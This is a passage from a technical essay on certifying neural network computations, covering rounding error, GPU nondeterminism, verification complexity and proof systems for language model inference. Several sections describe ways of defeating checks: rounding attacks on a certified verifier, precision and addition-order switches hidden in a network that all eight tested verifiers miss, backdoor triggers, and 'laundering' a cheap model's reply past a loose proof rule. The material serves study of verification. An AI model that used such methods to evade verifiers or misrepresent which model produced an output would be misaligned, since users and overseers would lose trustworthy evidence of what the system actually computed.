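Two activations between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so any bound above 1 is useless. An average weight size of 1/32 is enough to make $A = 32$, and the bound then becomes useless at the third layer. With 8-bit weights, the bound reaches 0.5 after one layer.

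Rounding can't change which token a language model scores highest if the gap between the two highest next-token scores is more than twice the error bound for those scores. Attention makes such a bound harder to obtain. When every attention score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, softmax can change each share by a factor of up to $e^{2\varepsilon}$. That is a change of about 2% for an error of 0.01, but a factor of more than 7 for an error of 1.

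Real networks usually accumulate much less error than the table shows, because the table assumes that all the errors have the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of 1,024 of them is typically nearer to 32 times the size of one error than to 1,024 times. This cancellation helps to explain why rounded networks work, but we can't rely on it in a proof if an opponent may choose the input.

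More precision restores the guarantee, but the number of bits needed grows with depth. With $A = 32$, each extra layer multiplies the bound by about 32, and offsetting that takes five more bits per number. A network with 100 layers therefore needs roughly 500 extra bits per number, which is polynomial but far more than any format used by AI hardware provides.

### Verifying the integer model itself

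A verifier can avoid the error bound by treating the integer model as the network to be verified. If the model violates the property being checked on some input, that input is the certificate, and the checker runs the model on it once. For an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each, the certificate is 6,272 bits long.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks, whose values are rounded in this way, is PSPACE-hard when requirements can refer to individual bits of the output. They conclude that quantised networks are harder to verify than ideal ones.

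Alsmann and colleagues found that the extra hardness depends on how the problem states the number of bits per value. If the problem states this number in binary, it needs only 20 bits to specify a width of one million, but each value then takes a million bits. An input can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description, so it no longer counts as a short certificate. Henzinger and colleagues' proof uses these long values to store entire truth tables in single numbers.

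Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for a network whose weights are already stored at the given width, whether the requirements are on individual bits or are linear inequalities. With linear inequalities, it stays NP-complete even when the width is written in binary, assuming that rounding the weights takes polynomial time. It is PSPACE-complete only when the width is written in binary and the requirements are on individual bits, and it may be harder for floating-point formats without a fixed exponent length. The results for widths written in binary don't affect an 8-bit network on an 8-bit chip.

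Verification tools still work less well on rounded networks than on ideal ones. Rounding turns the two straight pieces of ReLU into a staircase with a great many steps, so the linear programs that work well for ideal networks become very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues made the available tools up to a thousand times faster on two image tests, but these tools still couldn't handle networks nearly as large as tools for real-valued ReLU can.

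### Why the same program gives different answers

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between them grow with their size. In bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits, the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are even. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 has the same result:

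$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, computes them at the same time and combines the results. The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the low-level program for the operation. The choice of kernel depends on the GPU and on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. So the reply to one user can depend on how many other people are using the service. Kernels often keep running totals in a longer format than bfloat16, which makes the rounding differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

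In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed the same seven matrix products on three GPU models with standard software and 32-bit arithmetic. None of the seven results was identical on all three. Where the results from two GPUs differed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

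Such small errors matter when two possible next tokens have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (2026) measures how often a larger batch changes the next token while the text so far is identical. Across four models and three sets of problems, the rate was between 0.32% and 1.27%. After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so these changes accumulate. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, two 1,000-token replies would be identical less than 1% of the time.

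Measurements also show that agreement between runs can fall quickly as batch size grows. In *BlockLock* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model running on two GPUs repeatedly processed the same request alongside different sets of other requests. With ordinary batching, all pairs of runs agreed at a batch size of one, but only 72.4% agreed at two, 43.6% at four and 21.8% at eight. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch settings, even though the model always picked its highest-scoring token.

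A floating-point run can still have a short certificate, because Boolean clauses can describe its operations just as they describe whole-number arithmetic. The certificate must also record the order of the additions, and the checker needs the hardware's exact rounding rules. The second requirement is hard to meet for Nvidia's GPUs, because their matrix units follow undocumented rules that change between generations. Researchers have worked out some of these rules by experiment and can reproduce the results on an ordinary processor, but Cooper and colleagues report that this is about ten times slower.

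### Correct proofs about the wrong function

A verifier usually analyses the real-valued network, but users run the floating-point program. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that this can make a guarantee false. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that claims to determine whether any small change to an image can alter its classification. Their attack had three steps:

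1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it as safe.
2. They asked MIPVerify for the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification.
3. They added random changes of up to about two ten-millionths per pixel, hoping that rounding errors would do the rest.

Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with each of five ways of computing the network, and found a counterexample to the guarantee in 82 of the 320 combinations. The fastest method of computing convolutions, which also had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of those 82. Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of the guarantee, so these results don't give the failure rate for ordinary images. MIPVerify also uses floating-point arithmetic in its own calculations, so some of its claims may have been false even for the real-valued network.

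More careful calculation would fix that second problem but not the mismatch with the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the mismatch by hiding a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version of the switch computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent $2^{24} + 1$. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

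Other switches depend on the order of addition. One network got 0.11% of the images right when a GPU processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when the same GPU processed them in batches of ten. Testing the network only in batches of ten would not reveal the problem.

The hardest switch for verifiers sums 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$ and subtracts it again. In that order the result is 512, the exact answer. If $2^{24}$ comes first, each later 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. Many verifiers compute lower and upper bounds through the network and round them outwards for safety. But if they add in the usual order, both bounds stay close to 512, and the possible result 0 lies far outside them.

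All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed both this switch and the one for precision. The precision attack worked, but none of their test environments triggered the 512 switch, so that switch shows only a gap in the proofs.

A proof can cover the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same rounding as the program. If the order can vary with the hardware, the verifier has to account for the worst one, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

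Jia and Rinard propose designing the network so that the order of additions can't affect the result. For example, if every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. If the hardware's error is always below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. Networks trained to use only Boolean values are the extreme case of this approach.

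### Making a rerun match

Repeatable arithmetic would also make execution claims much easier to check. *DiFR* (2025) points out that with fixed hardware, fixed software and deterministic kernels, a checker can rerun the model and test whether the results match exactly. Without these conditions, an honest company can fail that test.

One solution is to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. Cooper and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, which do this, make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and still give different results on different GPU models. Cooper and colleagues' own kernels use only operations whose rounding the IEEE 754 standard specifies, in an order that depends only on the matrix sizes. In seven test cases, the results were identical to the last bit on all three GPU models. The kernels were also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast,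 the previous best method for getting the same results on different GPUs. They don't cover attention, whose results could still vary.

*BlockLock* instead keeps the shape of each batch fixed, and all its tested runs matched. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text with fast, variable kernels and regularly recomputes the latest tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If the recomputed tokens differ from the originals, the system returns to the last confirmed token and continues from there. Few tokens change, so the system keeps most of what the fast kernels generated.

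Whole numbers remove the ordering problem more directly. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, studies models that multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products in a 32-bit total. No product is larger than 16,256, so a sum of up to 132,104 products can't overflow, and adding them in any order gives exactly the same total.

Even so, two standard kernels for these models agreed to the last bit in only 8 of 196 layers. The model multiplies each total by decimal scaling factors to return it to its usual range, and the two kernels rounded differently in this step. Chen replaced the factors with powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point number's exponent, so it causes no rounding error while the result stays within the format's normal range. All 196 layers then agreed, and models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced identical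 text with both kernels on all eight test prompts, whereas none of the texts had matched with the original factors.

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed only slightly, by between −0.28% and +0.48%. Chen ran all these tests on one model of GPU, so they show agreement between kernels but not between different kinds of hardware.

This is encouraging for certificates, because integer arithmetic is the easiest kind to prove and is also practical to run. But the company must serve the integer model to its customers. Otherwise, a valid proof may be about a different reply from the one the customer received. The same mismatch occurs with the proof system FlashProve.

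### Accepting small differences

A checker can instead accept any result that is close enough. *TAO* (2025) proposes a separate tolerance for each operation, so that companies can keep using different kinds of fast floating-point hardware. The certificate then shows only that an honest run, with its rounding errors, could have produced the output.

It is difficult to choose a tolerance that accepts all legitimate rounding differences but no faults. Chen tested this by adding faults to the final scaling operation and comparing the results with correct ones. The tolerance was the smallest that allows for any legitimate difference, one step between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. Four of the five kinds of fault in this operation escaped every check in every test, because they never moved a result by more than one step. A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because it would reject correct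 kernels. By contrast, giving the two kernels different input data could change results by tens of thousands of steps, which would exceed any reasonable tolerance.

So a tolerance can expose a large substitution while still allowing small manipulations. At *MarginGate*'s rates, a 1,000-token reply would contain roughly three to thirteen tokens that rounding alone could change. If a checker accepts either of two tokens at five such points, a dishonest company can choose among 32 replies that would all pass.

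## Claims about every input: why short certificates may not exist

Even an exact certificate for one output doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs. Suppose a bank claims that its network never lowers a loan applicant's score because of a higher income. Two applications that differ only in income disprove the claim if the one with the higher income gets the lower score, and anyone with the weights can check this by running the network twice. If no such pair exists, the claim is true, but the bank has no comparably simple proof to show.

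The same asymmetry holds for every property of this kind. One bad input is a short certificate that the property fails, but the claim that no bad input exists is in coNP. A general system of short certificates for such claims would imply NP = coNP, because a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula.

### From a formula to a network

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a CNF formula with at most three literals per clause has a satisfying assignment. It is NP-complete, so a problem that can express it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Our example has three clauses:

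$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\neg a \lor b \lor \neg c) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b \lor c).$$

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turns each clause of a formula into the expression $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the clause's literals and $\neg a$ is written as $1 - a$. If the inputs are 0 or 1, this expression equals 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one. For a formula with three clauses, the expressions add up to 3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

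But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, every literal is ½, and three of them add up to 1.5. Each clause then counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by also computing

$$\text{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

for each input $x$ and requiring the result to be at most $\varepsilon$. They believed that only values close to 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this test excludes nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x = ½$, for example, both terms are zero. The theorem was true, but this part of its proof was wrong.

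Their repair uses $\text{ReLU}(½ - x) + \text{ReLU}(x - ½)$, which is the distance between $x$ and ½. For inputs from 0 to 1, this distance reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can add up these distances and subtract $\text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ for every clause. With $n$ variables, the output can reach $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every subtracted term is 0. In the example, the assignment (1, 0, 0) gives the required 1.5. The assignment (1, 0, 1) violates the second clause and gives 0.5, and setting every input to ½ gives 0. So verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

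Wurm gives a version with two hidden layers that needs no restriction on the inputs:

1. For each variable with input $z$, the network computes a "true" signal, $2(z - ½)$, and a "false" signal, $2(½ - z)$. It replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, which takes two ReLU nodes per signal.
2. For each clause, it adds the signals for the three literals and replaces any sum above 1 with 1.
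3. The output is the sum over all clauses.

The example needs 19 nodes besides the inputs, and gives these values:

| Input $(a, b, c)$ | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fractional input never produces a higher output than the assignment it rounds to. If the rounded assignment violates a clause, all three signals for that clause are zero, and every other clause contributes at most 1. With $m$ clauses, the maximum output is therefore $m$ if the formula has a satisfying assignment and at most $m-1$ otherwise.

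In the example, the claim "the output never exceeds 2" is false, and (1, 0, 0) is a short refutation. For a formula with no satisfying assignment, the corresponding claim is true, and any certificate for that claim also proves the formula is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so short certificates for all true claims about ReLU networks would give short certificates for every problem in coNP.

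The hardness does not depend on peculiar weights, although these constructions build networks from formulas and nobody deploys such networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it remains when all weights and biases come from just three values: zero, any one positive number and any one negative number. Wurm also cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian showing that, even with random noise added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

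The earlier version of Sälzer and Lange's work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit. With 20 such nodes, a verifier can try all 1,048,576 patterns of active and inactive nodes and solve a linear program for each. All these results concern the worst case, so the length of proofs for trained networks has to be measured.

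### Sorting other properties

Wurm sorts many other properties by the order of the words "some" and "every" in their definitions. The table gives the results for ReLU networks.

| Property | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed input can produce a forbidden output | some input | NP-complete |
| Outputs stay within given bounds | every input | coNP-complete |
| Two networks compute the same function | every input | coNP-complete |
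| Secret parts of the input never affect the output | every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Raising one input never lowers the output | every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Changing a protected attribute never changes the decision | every input | coNP-complete |
| An output in a given range reveals the input to within a given distance | every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| A trigger from a finite set forces one decision | some trigger, every input | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
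| A small change can alter the decision, wherever we start | every input, some change | in $\Pi_2^P$ |

One verifier can handle several of the coNP-complete properties. For example, to test whether a secret can affect the output, we can make two copies of the network, give them the same public inputs but different secrets, and check whether their outputs can differ.

Backdoors are harder to certify. A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, which forces a decision chosen by the attacker. The trigger is short, but it isn't a complete certificate, because the checker still has to confirm that it works on every image. The claim that some trigger works on every image has the form of the problems in $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP and coNP. A certificate that a network has no backdoor must show, for every possible trigger,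 an image on which that trigger fails, and a patch of ten 8-bit pixels has $2^{80}$ possible triggers.

Wurm's theorem implies that a scanner can't find every backdoor by making polynomially many queries to a perfect robustness verifier, unless $\Sigma_2^P$ is much smaller than researchers expect. Some scanners instead let the trigger take any real value and search for it with gradients, which changes the problem. In the network above, an input of ½ makes a variable neither true nor false, which no trigger made of zeros and ones can do, so a clean network can appear to have a backdoor. Wurm suggests that this might explain why such scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted, but doesn't test this experimentally.

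### How long proofs must be

A proof system for unsatisfiable formulas is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts some proof for every unsatisfiable formula and no proof for any satisfiable one. Unless NP equals coNP, no such system has polynomial-size proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. The formulas that require longer proofs may differ between systems.

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ, so researchers in proof complexity, a field founded by Cook and Reckhow, study particular proof systems. The simplest is resolution, which derives $(A \lor B)$ from $(A \lor x)$ and $(B \lor \neg x)$. This is valid because $A$ must be true if $x$ is false, and $B$ must be true if $x$ is true. A proof ends when it derives the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. For example, $(a \lor b)$ and $(a \lor \neg b)$ give $a$, and combining $a$ with a third clause, $\neg a$, gives the empty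 clause.

Stronger systems allow more complicated lines:

| System | What each line may contain | Longest proofs known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution over parities | An OR of statements such as "$x + y + z$ is odd" | Exponential |
| AC⁰-Frege | Formulas of constant depth with AND, OR and NOT | Exponential |
| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 2 | The same, plus gates that count modulo a prime $p$ | Longer than any polynomial |
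| AC⁰[p]-Frege, depth 3 or more | The same | No such bound |

The bound for resolution over parities is new, and Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, describes it as an AI-assisted breakthrough by Braun. It concerns a version of the pigeonhole principle. If five people each choose a two-bit number, at least two must choose the same one. The claim that all five numbers differ therefore becomes an unsatisfiable formula with ten variables and 40 clauses, one for each pair of people and each number they could share.

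Wurm's construction also works for these longer clauses. It gives a network with ten inputs whose output never reaches 40. Counting to five is enough to prove this, but a proof in resolution over parities must become exponentially long as the numbers of people and choices grow. The difficulty comes from the proof format, since a system whose lines can contain threshold gates has short proofs of the ordinary pigeonhole principle (Krajíček 2026, *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems*). So a neural network verifier can produce enormous certificates for a claim that has a short proof in another format.

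Krajíček writes that researchers in proof complexity have sought a bound on AC⁰[p]-Frege for over thirty years. Conneryd's paper, dated 30 October, solves the depth-two case for random formulas, with proofs conceived mainly by AI models. It builds on a result by Pang about polynomial calculus, in which one writes clauses as polynomial equations and tries to derive 1 = 0 from them. Pang showed that if every such derivation needs polynomials of very high degree, AC⁰[p]-Frege proofs must be long.

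For a formula with $n$ variables and depth two, a degree close to $n/2$ is enough, and random formulas with clauses of up to about $\log n$ literals reach it. For depth three, the degree must be at least $n/2 - o(n/\log n)$. Conneryd proves that these random formulas do not reach this degree, so extending this approach to greater depths requires other formulas.

These bounds are far from separating NP and coNP, which would require a bound for every proof system, including ones much more powerful than AC⁰[p]-Frege.

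### The exponential time hypothesis falls

Until October 2026, many researchers also relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for formulas with $n$ variables. The strong version (SETH) held that for long enough clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying all $2^n$ assignments.

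OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, with a proof in the proof checker Lean of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. For any fixed clause length, the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$. This refutes both hypotheses.

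Majdoddin (2026) explains where the square root comes from in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into a sum over $K$ tables, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. It rewrites the condition that two tables agree on their shared string as a sum of easier terms, some positive and some negative, then merges groups of tables and repeats this at the next level. Each level squares the number of tables, which doubles $\log K$, and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. After $j$ levels, $\log K is $2^j$ times as large and the exponent is smaller by a factor of about $2^{j/2}$, so the saving grows like $\sqrt{\log K}$.

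This is far too slow to help in practice. Older methods solve 3-SAT in about $(4/3)^n$ steps, or $2^{0.415n}$. Even if the constant hidden in the new bound were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm would become faster than them only at about $2^{450}$ variables. The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin proves that no "grid" algorithm, a class that includes Anthropic's, gains anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. This estimate uses only the main term of the running time. OpenAI's main algorithm is outside that class, but it tries every assignment when there are fewer than about $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

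The new algorithms also don't speed up every NP problem. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows that even a logarithmic factor can be too much. When a problem's solution must be a connected part of a graph, the natural way to express connectedness takes about $n \log n$ variables, which cancels the whole speedup.

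Neural network verification has the same difficulty. With 8-bit arithmetic, each multiply-add takes about 480 gates, and each gate becomes a variable. A layer of 1,000 nodes with 1,000 inputs each would need 480 million variables. Trying every pattern of active and inactive nodes takes $2^{1000}$ linear programs, which is infeasible but far less work than a method whose exponent starts at 480 million.

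The refutation of ETH also limits how long certificates need to be. A complete record of a run proves that a formula is unsatisfiable, so for any fixed $c > 0$, every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula now has a certificate shorter than $2^{cn}$ once $n$ is large enough. This bound is still far from polynomial. ETH was a claim about time, and a problem that takes exponential time to solve can still have short certificates for both answers, so the failure of ETH does not settle whether NP equals coNP.

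### What remains of the hardness results

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 satisfiability hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves CNF formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every such $\varepsilon$.

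They also prove a general rule for transferring this hardness. If a translation turns formulas with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into instances of another problem with size at most about $(n+m)^b$, then no algorithm solves that problem in time $2^{L^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$, where $L$ is the length of the input. Wurm's translation into ReLU networks has linear size, so $b = 1$. Under the satisfiability hypothesis, verifying a network therefore takes more than $2^{L^{0.99}}$ steps in the worst case. The classifications in Wurm's table don't rely on any of these hypotheses.

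The results of Feischl and colleagues on numerical calculations did rely on SETH. They considered three tasks:

- integrating the function that a network computes
- solving the Poisson equation, a basic equation of physics, when a network supplies the source term
- multiplying a vector by a huge matrix whose entries a network supplies

The standard Monte Carlo method for integration averages the network's output at random points, and needs 100 times as many points to make the error ten times smaller. Feischl and colleagues showed that a method whose error consistently fell with a better power of the running time would contradict SETH. Their translation from formulas to networks is still correct, but it no longer leads to a contradiction, because a method whose error fell with any fixed power of the running time would solve the formulas in time $2^{cn}$ for some $c$, and the new algorithms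 are faster than that for large enough $n$.

Under the satisfiability hypothesis, the same argument excludes only methods whose error falls much faster than any fixed power. A better integration method may still not exist, because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

### Certificates made of examples

The word "certificate" has another meaning when someone can test a network but can't read its weights. In that setting, a certificate is a list of inputs with their correct outputs, chosen so that only one function in a given class fits the list. A network in that class that gives all the listed outputs must be correct on every input.

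The size of the list depends on which rival functions the class contains. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 63, and every function in the class outputs 1 from some threshold upwards and 0 below it. Two examples, an output of 0 for 19 and 1 for 20, identify the function with threshold 20. If the class also contains every function that differs from a threshold function at a single input, the list has to include all 64 inputs to rule out the rivals.

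Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that the same thing happens in threshold circuits of constant depth when the class grows by a single gate. They start with the class of functions that circuits with at most $s$ gates can compute, where $s$ is polynomial in the number of input bits $n$. At least one of these functions has a polynomial-size certificate. To find it:

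1. Choose an input on which the remaining functions disagree.
2. Keep whichever answer leaves fewer functions, which removes at least half of them.
3. Repeat until only one function is left.

The class has at most $2^{O(s(n+s)^2)}$ functions, so the number of steps is polynomial. This proves only that some function has a short certificate, and that function may not be the one a developer wanted the network to learn.

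If circuits are allowed one more gate, that gate can recognise a single input. For example, $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \geq 2$ holds for 101 and for no other three-bit input. If the extra gate is connected to the output gate with a large enough weight, it can make the answer wrong for that input without changing any other answer. For 20-bit inputs, this creates 1,048,576 rival circuits, each wrong on a different input. Each example rules out only one rival, so the shortest certificate contains every possible input. This holds for every function in the original class if the circuits have at least two layers of gates.

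The proof for transformers adds one attention head in the last layer and six numbers to the list at each position. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis assume an idealised form of attention, in which each position averages only the entries with the highest score.

A certificate that allows a polynomial number of wrong answers still needs exponentially many examples. Allowing a fixed proportion of errors gives a much weaker guarantee, because even 0.1% of all 64-bit inputs is about 18 quadrillion inputs.

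Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with extra supervision on the intermediate steps. Some models passed extensive checks but made errors on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one model to the next. This shows that testing can miss rare errors in practice, although these models learned their errors by accident, while the rivals in the proof are built to make them.

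The theorem limits only certificates made of examples. A checker who can read the weights might notice the extra gate immediately. If the weights exactly match those of a circuit already proved correct, comparing the two lists of weights is enough, however many inputs there are.

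## Measured costs of proving language model inference

The limits on claims about every input don't apply to a single run. An execution claim always has a polynomial-size certificate, and sum-check can make the proof short. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. General-purpose systems, which can prove a run of any program, are far too slow for large language models. On the blog of the proof company Succinct, Rothblum cites estimates that proving a computation this way takes ten thousand to a million times as much computation as performing it.

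Researchers have built proof systems specifically for neural networks. SafetyNets (2017) applied the layered sum-check protocol to small image and speech classifiers, replacing the usual activations with squares, which are already polynomials. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives figures for two later systems. zkLLM (2024) took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,048 tokens. zkGPT (2025) took about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor to produce a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

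### Proving that a value came from a table

In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Their own system covers every generated token and every operation in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 3. These operations include attention; normalisation, which rescales each token's list of numbers; and Gemma's rotary embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its list. The proof shows that the finished text is the correct output without retracing the generation loop. Putting that loop into a circuit would either make the circuit's size grow with the square of the text's length or require a computationally intensive model of computer memory.

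DeepProve combines sum-check with lookup arguments, which prove that every input-output pair the prover used for a nonlinear function appears in a public table. In LogUp, the version that Solberg uses, the checker first turns each pair into a single number with random multipliers. If the prover used the numbers $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and claims to have used table entry $t$ exactly $m_t$ times, the checker tests the equation

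$$\sum_i \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_t \frac{m_t}{Z - t}$$

at a random value of $Z$. Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 9, and the prover used 5, 9 and 5. Both sides are then $2/(Z-5) + 1/(Z-9)$. If the prover also used 7, the left side would gain the term $1/(Z-7)$, and nothing on the right could cancel it.

This argument can fail in modular arithmetic. Modulo 97, a prover who uses the false value 7 exactly 97 times adds $97/(Z-7)$, which is zero. The number of lookups in one equation must therefore stay below the prime. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, but a proof for 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups, each with its own count.

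DeepProve can prove about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which Gailly and colleagues say is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. At these rates, proving a 500-token reply from Gemma 3 would take nearly six minutes. Spreading the work over several machines raised the top rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

### Proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model

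Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, in early November 2026. It works with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. VerInf therefore took more than 5,000 times as long per token.

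The rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. In the main benchmark, the prover handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds, and each proof certifies only the token that follows its window. One GPU therefore certifies a new token about every nine seconds. But longer replies don't multiply this time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic also tested proofs covering every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. We would expect this, because one pass over a finished text scores every position.

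Each proof is about 18.8 MB, while the Boolean trace of a model with this many active parameters would take about a terabyte per token. A customer also downloads a 6.5 MB commitment to the weights, but doesn't need the weights, which would take up about 200 GB at four bits per weight.

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same prompts, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. So a 1,024-token request takes roughly a tenth of a second of GPU time to process and nine seconds to prove. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The certificate is useful to someone without the weights or the GPUs to run the model, but it wouldn't save time for someone who has both.

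The provider must also prepare a commitment to the model, which takes about 39 minutes. After roughly 16 million requests, the provider has to make a new commitment to keep the weights hidden.

Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, and a fast one written in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but the C++ verifier has no formal guarantee. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them.

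Nobody has formally verified the prover. This doesn't weaken soundness, but a faulty prover could reveal information about the weights. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof might also leak information about them, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version.

### Replies from a different function

FlashProve certifies an integer version of Maverick that always chooses the highest-scoring token. Anthropic compared this version with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Anthropic scored the replies without generating full proofs, but none of the replies could have been proved under the strict rule, even though no one had substituted another model.

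On two sets of encyclopedia text, the integer model's top choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each token in a reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. A model probably agrees with its integer version more often on text it generated itself than on an encyclopedia, but a long reply still offers many chances to differ.

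FlashProve therefore also has a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the top choice, within limits that the user sets. A proof under this rule shows that the integer model, given the prompt and the reply, assigned every checked token an acceptable score, but not that the model wrote the reply. A person, or a smaller model that often picks similar tokens, could have written it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the term "laundering" for one way of exploiting this. A company writes the reply with a cheap model and then runs the advertised model over the finished text once, which is much faster than having the advertised model write it token by token. The reply passes if every token falls within the limits. If the limits are strict, the advertised model would have been likely to write something similar anyway, but if they are loose, the customer may receive noticeably worse text along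 with a valid proof.

### Serving the model that the proof describes

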